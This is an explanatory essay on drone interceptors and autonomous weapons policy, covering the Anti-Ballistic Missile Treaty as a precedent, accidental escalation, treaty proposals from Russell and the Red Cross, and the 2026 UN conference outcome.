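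A country that relies on drones to strike back, as Iran did against American bases in 2026, could regard its neighbour's cheap Shahed interceptors as preparation for an attack and build more drones to overwhelm them. These interceptors can't stop nuclear missiles, so they matter less to a country that relies on nuclear weapons to retaliate.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the argument about retaliation in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If neither could protect its cities, neither would gain by striking first or need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. On the day they signed the treaty, the two countries also signed an interim agreement that limited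 the number of offensive missile launchers.

Both countries also wanted to keep ordinary air-defence missiles, which engineers could in principle adapt to stop ballistic missiles, so the treaty barred them from giving these missiles that ability or testing them for it. It also banned mobile systems, which are easy to hide, and required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of national territory and face outwards. Large radars took years to build and satellites could photograph them, so each side would have plenty of warning of a violation. In 1983, for example, the United States detected a Soviet radar far inland at Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

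The effect of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the arms race is hard to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun putting several warheads on each missile or soon would. The agreements of 1972 did not stop this, and both arsenals grew for another decade. Limiting defence removed one reason to build more warheads, but others remained. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller powers. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but most of the weapons he described make sense as ways to get around such defences.

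Some leaders, however, have argued in favour of missile defence. In 1967, when American officials proposed limits on it, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defensive weapons save lives and that offensive weapons should be restricted instead. Ronald Reagan made a similar argument in 1983, when he proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". On this view, if a defence is good enough, rivals have no reason to build missiles it would stop or to launch an attack that would fail.

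Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's advisers, said in 1985 that such a shield had to survive an attack on itself and cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Otherwise, the rival would build more missiles. Ukraine's interceptors seem to meet the cost requirement in a single engagement with an ordinary Shahed. They fail it if the defender has to keep two interceptors at each of 50 sites for every attacking drone, because each $35,000 drone the attacker adds then requires $500,000 of interceptors.

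The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is only a partial precedent for drones. A few nuclear missiles can destroy a country, so even a mediocre missile defence seemed dangerous to a rival that depended on its missiles getting through. A defender gains a great deal from stopping most drones, because the few that get through cannot destroy the country. Limiting ordinary interceptors to preserve the threat from Shahed attack drones would lead to many deaths and add little stability. The case for limits is much stronger for machines that could find or stop nuclear weapons. The treaty's methods, especially its rules on testing, mobility and the siting of radars, may be more useful than its purpose.

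### Wars fought between machines

Some supporters of military robots hope that if both sides send machines to fight, the machines can destroy each other and no one has to die. There is some basis for this hope. An interceptor that rams a Shahed over a field saves anyone at the Shahed's target, and its pilot can work from a safer place than a fighter pilot who has to fly close to the Shahed and its debris.

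A government whose machines lose a battle still has soldiers, territory and its reasons for going to war, so it may keep fighting. Two governments willing to accept the result of a battle between machines could settle their dispute by any other contest they agreed on. A government may make peace after a defeat in the air, but it does so because people in its cities are now exposed to attack, not because it lost machines.

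Events in Ukraine support the reply more than the hope. Russia lost over 90% of the drones it launched in May 2026 and responded by building faster ones. Both armies have lost enormous numbers of drones, and neither has given up. Because factories can replace lost machines, armies also target the factories, the power stations that supply them and the crews, so people come under attack again.

Kallenborn points out that governments may go to war more readily when they risk fewer soldiers, which also weakens the hope that robots will save lives. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill 100,000 people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If robots cut the deaths in such a war to 40,000 but tripled its chance, the average would rise to 1,200. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the chance of war might not change at all, but counting the soldiers who stay out of one battle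 isn't enough to show that robots save lives.

### Automatic escalation

Defences that react within seconds could also start a fight that nobody chose. On a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell described a scenario in which autonomous weapons misread a neighbouring country's actions and respond with force. The neighbour's weapons correctly identify this as an attack and strike back. The exchange then grows so fast that people may not be able to contain it before it becomes serious.

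In this account, the second set of weapons makes no mistake, so improving its recognition would not help. Kallenborn said on the same podcast that a swarm could go wrong even if none of its machines misread anything, because many small pieces of correct information can add up to a bad conclusion.

Suppose an interceptor chases a hostile drone across a border at 300 km/h, or 5 km a minute. To the country below, it is another unknown aircraft approaching fast. If each side answers every machine that crosses with two of its own, 30 seconds later, the first interceptor leads to a wave of 16 machines after two minutes and 1,024 after five. An officer who takes five minutes to find out what is going on, rather than two, may therefore face a war instead of a small skirmish. But if each side sends on average only one machine for every two that cross, the exchange soon dies out.

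The rules for responding therefore matter more than the speed of the software. An interceptor that can attack only uncrewed aircraft, and only over its own territory, gives the other side little reason to retaliate. Automatic strikes on a drone's launch site are far more dangerous because they hit people and equipment on the other side and give it a reason to retaliate. Governments could let software handle interception but require human approval for any strike across a border, while losing little protection. A 40-second delay in launching an interceptor at an approaching jet drone brings the meeting point 2 km closer to the target, but a strike on a launch site that has already fired can usually wait.

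Financial markets have faced this problem. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Rival armies have no shared exchange to halt their machines, so each would have to build in its own pauses and trust the other to do the same.

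No war is publicly known to have begun this way. Kuwait's mistaken attack on three American fighters in March 2026 did not escalate, because the two countries were allies and could talk at once. The same mistake between enemies, with software choosing the response, could have escalated. Russell thought accidental escalation was an issue for larger weapons too. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an autonomous submarine would not be a weapon of mass destruction and would meet few civilians underwater, but that it raised separate questions about stability.

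### Two ways of drawing a limit

Most treaty proposals would allow machines that attack only other machines. They differ in where they set the boundary between permitted and banned machines, and in how anyone would check compliance.

Russell proposed to the Lords committee a ban on lethal autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which would cover the physical weapons and not the software. If piloted and autonomous weapons looked the same, a manufacturer could pass an inspection and then reprogram every drone once the inspectors had left. He therefore proposed design rules for piloted weapons as well. They would need a physical gap between the computer and the firing circuit, and the number of weapons would have to correspond to the number of stations from which people can pilot them. To stop large-scale diversion of civilian drone parts, he also suggested copying the Chemical Weapons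 Convention, under which governments monitor civilian chemicals that could be used in weapons.

A big advantage of these rules is that inspectors can check them by looking at a circuit and counting control stations. But the counting rule works badly for disposable drones. One station can fly a thousand one-way drones, one after another, so a large stockpile would not be evidence of autonomy. Interceptor manufacturers such as SkyFall also want one operator to supervise several interceptions at once, which the rule would discourage unless the treaty exempted protective machines. That exemption would let factories legally produce large numbers of small autonomous aircraft, which somebody could adapt to attack people.

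The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict all others. Effects can be hard to predict because, as Anews explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross contrasts this with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

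| | Russell's ban | Red Cross line |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Lethal autonomous weapons for use against people | Autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably |
| How to check compliance | Inspect factories, circuits and piloting stations | Review weapons before use and investigate strikes afterwards |
| Interceptor that attacks only drones | Outside the ban, though the design rules might affect it | Allowed if predictable, with restrictions |
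| Main weakness | Small workshops could still convert civilian drones | A software update could change what a weapon targets |

The Red Cross line fits the moral objection more closely and applies to weapons of any size. Russell's rules are easier to verify and address the danger he considers greatest, mass attacks by small groups. The two would work well together, with the Red Cross line as the rule and Russell's design limits as one way to enforce it. Neither would remove the problem of objects with people inside, since a weapon that targets only vehicles can still kill everyone on a bus.

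### What the UN conference decided

The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. It agreed that a group of government experts would spend two more years preparing a text on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether the text would be binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the decision with countries' proposals.

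| Proposal or decision | Type of text | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A further proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | Legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

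The American delegation argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The decision is still a small step forward. Previously, the experts only had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. They must now write the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding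 agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

Most countries want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. A majority is enough in the General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and this conference could not adopt its agenda.

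According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The review conference later endorsed the elements in the report. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. States should also be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible, and should guard against people trusting the machines too readily. The Red Cross complained that the experts had only restated general principles of law and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

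The elements would change little for protective robots. They exclude weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, which probably exempts most interceptors now in use. A fully automatic interceptor might fall under them if it could kill someone, but a careful defender would want the limits on area, duration and target anyway.

Even a binding protocol would apply only to countries that joined it. The convention has 128 parties, but by May 2026 only 111 had joined its protocol on blinding lasers, which is often praised for banning a weapon before anyone used it. The process is also slow. The experts will next meet in March 2027 and report in 2028, whereas Russia took about five months to make jet drones the majority of its long-range launches.

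### How limits and defences support each other

Defences work much better if something also limits the attack, even though governments that expect the talks to fail might conclude that defences are the only realistic answer. Suppose an enemy could build 1,000 autonomous drones for one raid without a treaty, but could hide only 50 from inspectors under one. The defenders have 120 interceptors, each with a 60% chance of success. They can see the result of each shot before taking the next, but have time for only three shots at any one drone.

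| | No defence | 120 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1,000 get through | 928 get through |
| Treaty, with 50 drones hidden | 50 get through | About 3 get through |

The interceptors barely reduce the damage unless the treaty is also in force. The treaty alone leaves the defender exposed to anyone who cheats, and inspectors have to find every small workshop. With both in place, about 3 drones get through and inspectors need to find only large factories, which Russell considers feasible. Defence also makes cheating less rewarding, so a government may feel safe enough to sign a treaty that it can't verify perfectly.

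Defences and treaties also cover different threats. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover piloted drones or bind countries that refuse to join, but interceptors and nets work against piloted drones and any drones those countries send. Treaty limits help most where defences are weakest. No existing system could protect a whole city from thousands of small autonomous drones, so preventing mass production matters more for these drones than for Shaheds.

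Def ences and treaties can also work against each other. A government confident in its interceptors may see less need for a treaty, and a state that signs one could hide banned weapons production in its interceptor factories. To make such cheating harder, states could borrow from the 1972 treaty and agree not to test interceptors against targets on the ground, to keep longer-ranged models away from borders, and to invite neighbours to watch exercises. Satellites cannot observe a small drone test as they could a giant radar, so these promises would depend much more on inspectors and trust. But the example of West and East suggests that modest evidence may be enough when two governments are close to trusting each other. Such evidence would do little for Russia and Ukraine, where the attacks are already under way and each side knows what the other's drones are for.
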